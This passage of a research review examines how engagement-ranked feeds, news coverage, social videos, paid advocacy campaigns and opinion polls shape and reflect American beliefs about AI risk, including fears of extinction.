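The models described so far use parameter values that their authors chose. In *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023) instead estimated nearly all of theirs from data on French political Twitter in autumn 2021. They measured how often about 110,000 very active users posted and retweeted, how retweeting declined as the gap in opinion between reader and author grew, and how much users' opinions moved after a retweet. To measure tone, they used a language model to classify 190,000 tweets as negative or not.

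The researchers then simulated a month of activity under four feeds. One was chronological, and the other three ranked messages by their predicted chance of a retweet, based on tone, popularity or both. The feed that used only tone showed users 26% more negative content on average than the chronological feed. If half the messages from the accounts someone follows were negative, about 63% of the messages in their feed would be. But overexposure exceeded 300% for some users, including some with no preference for negative messages.

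Negativity and division had different causes. The feed that used only tone produced about the same spread of opinion within and between groups as the chronological feed. The two feeds that used popularity split users into groups, with opinions more alike within each group and further apart between groups. These two feeds gave the most weight to how often a user had previously retweeted the same author. A platform could therefore reduce alarm in its feed without making opinions less divided, or make opinions less divided without reducing alarm.

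In further simulations on artificial networks, users who posted only negative messages were more than twice as common among the most popular 1% as in the whole population. Negative users gained prominence even in the chronological feed, because readers stopped more often at their posts.

Chavalarias and colleagues conclude that feeds designed only to maximise engagement "necessarily" overexpose users to negative content. In their model, this happens whenever users have any preference for negative messages, and the strength of that preference hardly matters. But the result requires that preference. Negative posts on news organisations' Facebook pages got fewer reactions and comments, so the same kind of software could learn to show less negative news there.

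The 26% figure also comes from a simulated feed, and Twitter's own ranking used many more signals. The audit of Twitter's real feed provides a rough check. There, ranking raised the share of angry political tweets by about a fifth. The two studies measured different things, but the similar size of their effects makes the simulation more believable.

The simulation provides less evidence about beliefs, because Chavalarias and colleagues inferred each user's political position from retweets and assumed that it changes only when the user retweets something. Under this assumption, someone who reads fifty frightening posts about AI but shares none of them would not change her views.

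### When viral content reduces polarisation

Davidson and Ye reached a more hopeful result with a feed modelled on TikTok. Their 500 simulated users watch, like or dislike items that take evenly spaced positions on one topic. The software scores each item by the user's past likes and viewing time and by the item's recent popularity among all users. Each simulation runs for 1,000 steps, and the researchers repeated every setting 50 times.

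When popularity counted for less than half of the score, opinions became more polarised. When it counted for more than half, one item usually went viral and polarisation fell substantially. The number of available positions mattered as well:

| Positions available | Typical result |
|---|---|
| 2, both extreme | Users moved towards the two ends |
| 3 to 9 | One item went viral and opinions gathered around it |
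| 11 or more | Users saw items close to their own view and changed little |

This helps reconcile the earlier models. Rossi and colleagues offered their user only two extreme positions and found that opinions became more extreme, while Lanzetti and colleagues allowed any position and found an example in which the population looked unchanged. If feeds present AI as either salvation or doom, the first row is the closest match. Polarisation would be less likely in this model if feeds included many intermediate views.

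Viral items moderated opinions because they were almost always neutral or nearly so. This happened because the simulated users like items near their own opinion, and with opinions spread around the middle, a neutral item is near more users than an extreme one. Davidson and Ye compare such items to the harmless jokes and memes that go viral in reality, but a joke unrelated to AI gives people no view on AI to adopt. If angry or frightening posts spread best, the viral item could be one of those instead.

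With four positions to choose from, none of them neutral, opinions gathered around a viral item that leaned to one side. Virality can therefore reduce disagreement while creating a shared error. For example, a single popular video that overstates the danger of AI would bring people's views closer together but move them away from the evidence.

Simulated users who began with moderate opinions were easier to polarise than those who were already divided. Under the most personalised feeds, polarisation rose by about a third in the moderate population but fell in the divided one. Opinions about AI may resemble the moderate case if they are less settled than party loyalties, but these simulations cannot be used to check this.

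### What the results depend on

Most recommender models treat engagement as a sign of agreement. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) acknowledges that this is a simplification, because people also engage with things they find offensive or enraging. In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) design recommendations that limit polarisation, but still use agreement as a proxy for engagement.

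Changing this assumption can reverse a result. Suppose the user in the model by Rossi and colleagues clicked mainly on articles she disagreed with. The software would keep showing her the opposite view, which would pull her opinion back toward the middle. That outcome requires people to be persuaded by articles they click on in anger, which is doubtful. A feed full of infuriating posts about AI might moderate users' opinions, harden them, or annoy users without changing their opinions, and the models can't predict which until someone measures how people respond. The models probably describe likes better than replies, since on X people's replies matched their values poorly.

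In the simulations in *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026), runaway polarisation became more likely when people changed their attitudes in larger steps and when they differed more in how they responded to others. These differences mattered because people who polarised first influenced the rest. A model in which everyone is identical, as in the error calculation above, would leave out this effect. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) identifies conditions under which recommendations that are optimal by the designer's own measure can still make opinions unstable.

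Empirical support for the models is uneven. Davidson and Ye call the Friedkin-Johnsen model one of the few with extensive empirical support. Yet Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, wrote that existing models borrowed from physics lacked systematic testing. They observed how 59 people revised their answers to factual questions after seeing someone else's answer and how confident that person was. Factual questions have answers that people can look up, so their behaviour in this study may be a poor guide to how people revise a forecast about AI.

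Moussaïd's model of risk perception has only indirect support. Surveys find divided views of risk, friends tend to hold similar views, and online searches about a danger come in spikes. The model reproduces all three patterns when people talk a lot and search little, so Moussaïd argues that real populations behave this way. However, other models might reproduce the same patterns.

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) also criticizes both the Friedkin-Johnsen and bounded-confidence models for reducing opinions to numbers and ignoring the words people exchange. On a single scale, someone who fears deepfakes and someone who fears extinction could both score 0.7, and the models would treat them as agreeing. Some researchers now simulate conversations between language models instead. These simulations include the words, but language models may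 not change their minds as people do.

### Models of AI and the media

None of these models deals with beliefs about AI risk. The closest work is about the safety of AI products. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) models companies that choose whether to make a safe product, which costs more, and users who choose whether to adopt it. Users can trust every product, refuse them all, or follow a media outlet's advice. A good outlet investigates and is usually right, but users have to pay for it. A bad outlet is free, but its advice is no more accurate than a coin toss.

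With one set of values from the paper, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The good outlet is right 90% of the time and costs 0.05. A user who follows it gets 0.31 on average when products are safe and −0.13 when they are unsafe. Paying for its advice therefore beats trusting every product when more than about 12% are unsafe.

The simulated populations often cycle. Good journalism makes unsafe products unprofitable, so companies make safe ones. Users then stop paying for advice and trust every product, which lets unsafe products return and makes the journalism valuable again. From about 39% of the starting points tested, the market instead collapsed, leaving only unsafe products and no users.

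*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds regulators to a game of this kind and examines whether commentators do more good by investigating regulators or developers.

In the product-safety model, media errors are random, so they make users less certain without pushing them towards alarm or complacency. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave users with several sources and biased outlets to future work, and their model excludes harms to society as a whole. It would also be difficult to adapt to beliefs about extinction, because a user who trusts an unsafe product suffers for it and can switch strategy, but someone with a mistaken view of extinction risk gets no such correction.

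## What do news and social media show people about AI?

The calculations above used invented figures for what the media tell people about a risk. Researchers have begun to measure what the media actually say about AI by classifying thousands of news articles and videos. They find that leading North American newspapers are fairly cautious about AI, while popular videos mostly show it as a toy or a useful tool. These findings come from coverage of AI itself rather than other subjects, but none of the studies tracked what individual people saw.

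### Cautionary stories in North American news

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared news coverage of AI in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman searched 12 English-language news organisations for articles from January 2022 to 9 September 2024 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and found 48,201. Many only mentioned AI in passing, so they had the language model GPT-4o name each article's three central topics and kept the 8,924 articles where AI was one of them. They drew a comparison group of 4,000 from the rejected articles, 1,000 from each region.

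They then asked GPT-4o and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each story in one sentence and reduce it to one to three keywords. For example, a report about a lawyer whose chatbot invented court cases might have the moral "Check what a machine tells you", with the keywords "prudence" and "accountability". They wanted to capture why someone told the story, which a count of topics would miss. A moral counted as cautionary if it had at least one of 13 keywords, including "risk", "safety", "privacy" and "fairness".

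Morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias were more common in North American stories about AI, while morals about progress, prosperity and cooperation were more common elsewhere. The paper's coefficients imply that about 58% of North American AI stories had a cautionary moral, compared with about 43% in the other regions.

These percentages depend heavily on which model classified the stories. For North America, Gemini classified about 67% of the stories as having cautionary morals, and GPT-4o about 49%. That difference is bigger than the one between regions. The regional gap appeared with both models, so it is more trustworthy than either percentage. "Cautionary" is also a broad label. It would include a story whose moral is that companies should earn their customers' trust, even if the story made AI look harmless.

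### Alarm about AI or ordinary bad news?

North American journalists might be unusually worried about AI, or they might write negatively about most things. To find out which, Piper and Pearman also had the models rate each article as negative, neutral or positive.

| | AI articles rated negative | Comparison articles rated negative |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| Other regions | 12.8% to 14.7% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

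North American newspapers' articles about AI were less likely to be negative than their other articles. The gap in negativity between North America and the other regions was also about as large for other articles (16 to 26 percentage points) as for AI articles (18 to 20 points). If AI had caused special alarm, the gap should have been clearly larger for AI articles.

The researchers also compared AI articles that had the same rating. This cut the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. The more negative tone of North American coverage therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gap. The remaining gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. They conclude that the caution mostly reflects a general habit of negative reporting.

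That conclusion is plausible, but the test has a flaw. The models were asked how each story represented AI, even when the article was not about AI. If a story mentioned AI only once, they may have rated the tone of the whole story, as the argument requires, or only the tone of that mention. The flaw also weakens the second result. If the rating measures how negatively a story portrays AI, it overlaps with the cautionary morals it is supposed to explain, and the gap would shrink even if North American journalists were alarmed about AI in particular. A random sample of ordinary news, rated for overall tone, would be a better comparison.

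Coverage from the other regions isn't a neutral standard either. One of the two Chinese outlets, China Daily, is state-owned and has reasons unrelated to evidence to cover technology favorably. The North American group consists of four newspapers that sell subscriptions: The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail. The study can't show whether the pursuit of clicks made their coverage negative. Journalists may just think their job is to look for problems.

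The data are also more than two years old, and AI coverage was already changing. According to Piper and Pearman's review of earlier work, coverage before chatbots arrived focused much more on productivity than on ethics or governance, and later studies found that coverage was growing more negative. Piper and Pearman suspect that regional habits will keep the pattern fairly stable, but nobody has yet repeated the analysis on 2026 coverage.

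### Which dangers the news covers

A rating for tone doesn't show which danger a story is about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles about AI that news sites in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to list the harms each article reported and to sort these into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. About 40% of the articles reported at least one harm. Among those, the four categories below were among the most common:

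| Category of harm | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 37.3% | 36.8% | 34.5% | 28.9% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Deliberate misuse | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 18.9% |

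News articles in the United States and South Africa most often covered economic, social and environmental harms, such as inequality. Those in the other four countries, including Australia, most often covered deliberate misuse, such as scams and cyberattacks. An article could appear in more than one category.

Loss of control falls under the broader category "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which accounted for 20.0% of these articles in the United States and 21.4% in Israel, the two highest figures. That category also includes ordinary unreliability, such as a chatbot breaking its own rules, so the share about extinction must have been smaller.

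Allaham and colleagues also grouped 69 American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets reported economic, social and environmental harms in 25.7% of their articles, compared with 36.7% for left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets more often reported misuse (43.1% against 36.2%) and discrimination (36.1% against 24.9%).

However, the two sides often wrote about different harms. Right-leaning outlets wrote about governments using AI to promote a left-wing agenda, and about Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right content, and about a facial recognition error that led police to arrest a pregnant woman. Two readers who both tell a pollster that they worry about biased AI could therefore want opposite laws.

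The safety stories also differed, centring on extinction, mass harm and loss of control in right-leaning outlets and on weak safeguards and unreliable answers in left-leaning ones. This observation comes from reading examples, not from a count, and right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles. In earlier research on Britain, Brennen and colleagues found in 2018 that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, but Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in headlines a few years later.

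The researchers could read only 17.5% of the pages they tried to collect, because many had disappeared or were behind paywalls. Their sample leans towards free news sites, which depend more on advertising than the newspapers in Piper and Pearman's North American group.

### The same subject on five channels

Studies of news and of social media usually use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. *AI as We Describe It* avoids this by applying the same measures to news articles, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. It covers 21,773 items about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024.

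News had the most negative tone of the five sources, though it was neutral on average. YouTube and TikTok were the most positive, and the overall tone grew more positive over the two years. TikTok and Reddit mentioned risks less often than professional sources did.

YouTube videos were upbeat in tone but often warned of risks. About 76% mentioned a risk to the quality of information, such as invented facts or biased answers, compared with 79% of news articles. Measuring only tone would have missed these warnings. But few items on any channel explained that language models generate text from probabilities instead of looking facts up, which would help people understand why the errors happen.

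Most coverage also focused on single cases. About 75% of news articles described a specific person, event or product, and 32% placed the subject in a wider social or political context (some did both). On TikTok, 62% of videos described a specific case and 7% gave wider context. People who see many such cases and little context may find it hard to judge how common they are.

Coverage of AI may also be more positive when it is about health. Piper and Pearman found that North American news portrayed AI positively in health care, computer chips, retail and finance, and most negatively in politics. The upbeat tone on TikTok might not extend to videos about AI and elections.

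### 25,000 videos about AI

Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, a study published as a newsletter, covers AI in general and is more recent. Its researchers collected about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026, with more than two billion views in total. They transcribed them and used language models to sort them by stance and topic. Videos that "adopt" AI, by using it or recommending it, outnumbered those that "resist" it by about 3 to 1. The topic shares below are weighted by views:

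| Videos adopting AI | Share | Videos resisting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and visual effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Learning | 8% | General hatred of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

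If the 3-to-1 ratio also holds by views, resisting videos got a quarter of the total. Existential risk would then account for about 2% of all views (8% of that quarter) and energy for 1.5%. Scientific breakthroughs, one of the hopes that AI companies stress, made up less than 1% of the total.

The 3-to-1 ratio is unreliable, partly because the researchers found the videos by searching for keywords related to positive or negative views of AI. The result therefore depends on which keywords they chose. If every search phrase found 500 videos, 30 favourable phrases and 10 hostile ones would produce a 3-to-1 ratio, whatever the platforms contained. The search would also miss videos that explain AI without praising or attacking it. A random sample of everything viewers watched would avoid both problems, but outsiders can rarely get one.

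Memes are also hard to classify. A clip of dancing pandas made with AI shows that its creator used the technology, but not that the creator approves of it, and the clip may express no view on AI. One reader of the study objected to counting such clips as support. Excluding them lowers the ratio from 3:1 to about 1.7:1, again assuming that the ratio holds by views. Excluding the creative tools as well lowers it to about 1.3:1.

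Another reader pointed out that the study classified what creators made, not how viewers reacted. Viewers can watch an AI video with disgust and fill its comment section with complaints without changing how it is classified. Creators have noticed such reactions. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) reports that many creators and their business partners were reconsidering their use of AI after the science presenter Hank Green made headlines for using it.

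These objections matter most when the ratio is used to measure public approval. It has fewer problems as a measure of what people see, because a viewer who hates a video has still seen it. Memes should be counted too, since much of what people learn about AI from their feeds is that it can make funny animal content. The ratio does not measure how seeing this content affects their beliefs.

The amount of content about a topic also doesn't show how much it matters politically. Energy and data centres made up only 6% of the resisting videos, yet Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (August 2026) described the backlash against data centres as becoming a defining issue of the midterm elections. People may learn about a data centre from a planning notice or a neighbour and never see a video about it.

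### Who makes the content, and what they gain

Publishers and independent creators both gain from attention, but creators can respond to it faster. Newspapers rarely rewrite a story because it drew few readers, while a YouTube creator can change a video's title overnight. Drew Spartz says he did this with a failing video about an AI experiment, giving it a more frightening title. He has since moved from industry news towards stories of how AI might take over the world, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), which reprints a Washington Post report.

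AI companies both promote AI and warn about it. *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* (Plunkett, 2026) cites a CNBC report that companies have paid influencers up to $600,000 to promote AI. In September 2026, heads of major AI companies spoke more urgently about the dangers of their technology and called for a "pause" in its development, according to *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) by the digital rights group Fight for the Future. The group is suspicious of the companies' motives but thinks the danger is real.

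A warning from someone who builds AI is newsworthy whether or not it is sincere. Free Systems found that many of the most popular videos about existential risk simply show famous figures such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton or summarise their views. At an event in Berkeley, speakers advised creators to look for video ideas in companies' research papers, including those from companies the speakers hope to see regulated.

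Safety groups pay for some of the videos people see about AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, the Inquirer reports. In *Digital Media Accelerator*, FLI describes the programme as support for creators who raise awareness of AI developments, and argues on the same page that companies are racing to build systems they can't control. FLI also lists a separate $250,000 grant in *AI Narrative Project* (2026), meant to get storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media.

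Other programmes train people instead of buying individual videos. One eight-week fellowship required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a programme in July 2026 that let nearly 60 creators live rent-free in Berkeley for a month on condition that they posted a short video every day. In October, the Center for AI Safety (2026), another nonprofit, announced three initiatives to mobilise creators, including people in the music industry.

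Creators who take the money don't always share the funder's fears. Green made a sponsored video with ControlAI, a British group that warns about superintelligence, but told the Post that he leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us is silly. Some of the funded videos don't mention extinction.

### Campaign money

The largest sums come from the other side of the debate. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In its launch statement, Leading the Future (2025) promised to oppose policies that unduly constrain or delay AI development in the United States. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) covers the super PAC's fundraising and its nonprofit offshoot, Build American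 AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. Shortly before the nonprofit launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it would run ads about issues rather than candidates.

Two campaigns outside that network also promote AI. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* describes one run by the Innovation Council, which a former White House official started. TechNet, the technology companies' trade association, pays for the other and describes it in *AI for America is a $25 million initiative*. FLI has a national campaign for regulation that began in five states. Hardin (2026) announced it on FLI's behalf in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*.

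| Campaign | What it promotes | Sum | What the sum refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Fewer limits on AI development | Over $125 million | Raised by February 2026 | Axios |
| Innovation Council | President Trump's AI agenda | $100 million | Announced campaign | MediaPost |
| Build American AI | Data centres and related policies | About $50 million | Cash held in August 2026 | Axios |
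| AI for America | The benefits of AI | $25 million | Announced campaign | TechNet |
| Protect What's Human (FLI) | Regulation of AI | Up to $8 million | Announced maximum | Hardin |

Adding these amounts up would be misleading because some are promises and others are bank balances. Leading the Future has passed money to Build American AI, so the same dollars could appear twice. Super PACs also spend much of their money on electing or defeating candidates, and an advertisement about a candidate may contain nothing about AI risk.

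The industry isn't united either. A rival network, Public First, favours tighter rules. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. The two networks together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one New York candidate, Alex Bores. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and key individuals, but that total also includes donations to both sides.

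Spending on this scale didn't guarantee success. Sledge reports that the networks cut back sharply before the general election as anger over data centres and jobs grew. Stan (2026) found in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Candidates lose for many reasons, so these losses don't show that the advertising had no effect on voters.

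### Bought views and earned views

Advertisers can pay to show people messages about AI that nobody would have shared, and engagement-based ranking can spread posts without any payment. Either process can fill a feed with alarming or cheerful posts about AI, and users can't tell from the posts alone which one did.

Build American AI bought attention for its recruitment drive. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found from Google and Meta data that by March 2026 the group's advertisements had received 10 to 12 million views at a cost of $500,000 to $600,000, or roughly four to six cents a view. The advertisements asked people for their contact details to help America "beat China", and the group then presented its list of more than 500,000 names as grassroots support. Transformer notes that Public First's nonprofit arm also describes itself in flattering terms, claiming to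 fight "Big Tech" although Anthropic is its only disclosed donor.

Those views are few compared with the two billion in the Free Systems sample. But at the same price, the $50 million that Build American AI held in August could buy around a billion views. The group won't spend it all on advertising, and glancing at an advertisement isn't the same as watching a video. Still, paid messages could become a substantial part of what people see about AI, and a study of popular videos might miss them.

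With a sponsored video, the sponsor pays a creator, and the platform's ranking and the creator's existing audience then determine how far the video spreads. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. ControlAI paid to reach an audience that the creator had built through years of engagement.

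Such funding could matter more for existential risk than for AI in general, because there is less competing material. If existential risk accounted for 2% of the views in the Free Systems sample, or about 40 million views, a dozen collaborations as popular as ControlAI's would add 19 million. The share of funded videos is unknown because the study didn't separate sponsored from unsponsored content.

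Influencers can easily hide that a post is sponsored. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a watchdog group called the Midas Project traced tracking links in posts on X. The group concluded that more than 80 influencers were probably paid to promote articles about AI in at least two dozen campaigns, mostly without saying so. Only three of the articles took a cautious line on AI. Most of the others defended chip sales to China, attacked AI companies as "woke" or opposed regulation in other ways.

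Some of the articles also appear to have been bought. The website Trending Politics had labeled four of the five it contributed "Sponsored." A reader could therefore mistake a paid influencer's recommendation of a paid article for two independent opinions. Urban Legend, the marketing company behind the links, declined to comment. It works for many clients, and the investigation could connect only some of the campaigns to particular AI interests.

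According to an archived copy of its terms, Urban Legend paid influencers for each click or other action that their links produced, so even paid persuasion may favour provocative messages. At least one theme that these campaigns promoted was already in the news. Right-leaning outlets were writing about "woke" AI in the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected, which end in October 2024, about a year before most of the campaigns.

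## What does the public believe about AI risk, and is it mistaken?

Popular videos mostly show AI as a toy or a useful tool, yet more Americans view AI negatively than positively. Many say they fear it could end humanity, though few rank AI among their main political concerns. Researchers have no standard that could show the public overestimates the chance of extinction. They can check beliefs about how fast AI will improve, and the public seems to expect slower progress than is likely.

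### How negative Americans are about AI

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research site Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys that used random samples. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample.

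Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, four of which are in the table. Gallup's negative figure comes from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

| Pollster | Sample and dates in 2026 | Choice | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 3,488 adults, June 22–28 | More concerned or more excited, or equally both | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup | 3,270 adults, May 4–11 | More harm or more good, with a middle answer | Nearly 40% | 9% |
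| Quinnipiac | 1,397 adults, March 19–23 | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos | 2,545 adults, October 9–13 | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% |

When a survey offers no middle answer, many undecided people choose the positive side. Negative views outnumber positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey, where 37% chose the middle, but by only about 1.4 to one in the Ipsos survey. A journalist could therefore cite a good survey to report either overwhelming hostility or a fairly even split.

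Answers about the speed of AI development depend less on the options offered. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew had asked a similar question in February but also offered "not sure". In that poll, 63% chose "too quickly", 19% the right pace, 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure" (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). The extra option seems to have drawn people mostly from "about right" and "too slow".

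These findings don't describe the world as a whole. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* ranks Americans near the top of its list of countries for pessimism about AI, although most Americans call AI's current effect on society mixed. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, finds that people in Britain may also be more concerned than optimistic, but warns against applying its findings to other parts of the world.

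### From 16% to 73%

The share of Americans who seem to fear extinction from AI varies widely with the question. The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. It asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The poll included 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026).

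Four other polls asked about extinction in different ways: the Ipsos survey reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), two opt-in polls by YouGov (2025, 2026), and a poll of voters for the magazine The Argument, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

| What people said | Share | Sample | Date |
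|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% | 1,202 adults | September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% | 1,099 adult citizens | March 31–April 2, 2026 |
| There is a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | 2,545 adults | October 9–13, 2026 |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | 3,008 registered voters | May 29–June 3, 2026 |
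| AI is among the three most likely causes of human extinction | 16% | 1,128 adult citizens | August 14–16, 2025 |

The first two questions both ask about concern, but "could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than "will cause the end". YouGov also let people say they were not sure, and 18% did. Excluding them raises the share who were concerned from 45% to 55%, which closes about a third of the gap with Quinnipiac.

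The polls are six months apart, so opinion may also have changed, but that can't explain the whole difference between their results. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in September, the month of Quinnipiac's poll, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. Even the figure for liberals is well below Quinnipiac's 73%.

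People can worry about an outcome they consider unlikely, so "concern" is a poor guide to how probable they think it is. "High risk" is closer to a statement about likelihood, and half as many people agree with it. Many people probably hold a view in between. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents to another September poll saw a moderate risk.

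The question about the three most likely causes measures how AI compares with other dangers, so it can change which party appears more worried about AI. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats put AI in their top three. In October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI. Opinion may have shifted in between, but Democrats also had fewer places left for AI, because 56% of them put climate change in their top three, compared with 12% of Republicans.

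### Fear without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters said extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters considered extinction likely without naming AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. Roughly 7% of those who considered extinction likely therefore prioritised AI, hardly more than the 6% of voters overall.

Jain's title describes these voters as not caring, which goes further than the data. A voter who can name only two issues may choose rent and health care because they affect her this month, or because she thinks politicians can do something about them. She may also have used "likely" loosely. Still, the result is a reason not to infer political pressure from figures on how many people are afraid.

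Support for regulation is much broader than fear of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worry that AI will harm people by acting on its own, but most don't want to end development altogether.

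People worry more about misuse and job losses than about losing control of AI. In the Ipsos survey, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. News outlets also publish more articles about misuse and economic harm than about loss of control. This coverage may influence what people fear, but people may also fear hacking and layoffs more because these are more likely.

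### Comparing the public with experts

One way to judge whether a belief is mistaken is to compare it with what experts think, but experts disagree too much about the risk of extinction from AI to provide a single figure. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people debated long-term risks for months. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions, and the rest were mostly specialists in particular risks. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

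In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5%. Depending on how the question was phrased, between 38% and 51% of them gave an outcome this bad at least a 10% chance.

Neither AI researchers nor superforecasters are an obvious authority on the risk of extinction from AI. AI researchers know the technology but aren't necessarily good at forecasting. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. People who put the risk at 1% can find plenty of experts who agree with them, as can people who put it at 15%.

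Most polls also don't ask the public for a percentage. The 33% who see a "high risk" of extinction may not disagree with the median AI researcher, because most people would call a flight with a 5% chance of crashing extremely risky. To find out whether the public gives extinction a higher probability than experts do, pollsters would have to ask both groups for a percentage, using the same wording and time frame.

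The public and AI experts clearly differ on less extreme questions. In a comparison published in 2025, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences. Over the next 20 years, 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, while 39% of the experts and 64% of the public expected job losses. The share of the public expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades had risen to 71% by June 2026, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

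However, people who present papers at AI conferences are not specialists in employment, and many of them earn their living from AI. McClain and Park note that economists also disagree about jobs. The public is gloomier than people who build AI, but this difference doesn't show which group is right.

### Checking beliefs against events

Events can settle some of these disagreements. If someone predicts that data centres will use a tenth of American electricity in 2030, utilities will eventually publish figures that show whether the prediction was right. Predictions about which tests AI systems will pass by a given date can be checked too. But another year of human survival is barely any evidence between someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 15%, because both would expect humanity to survive that year.

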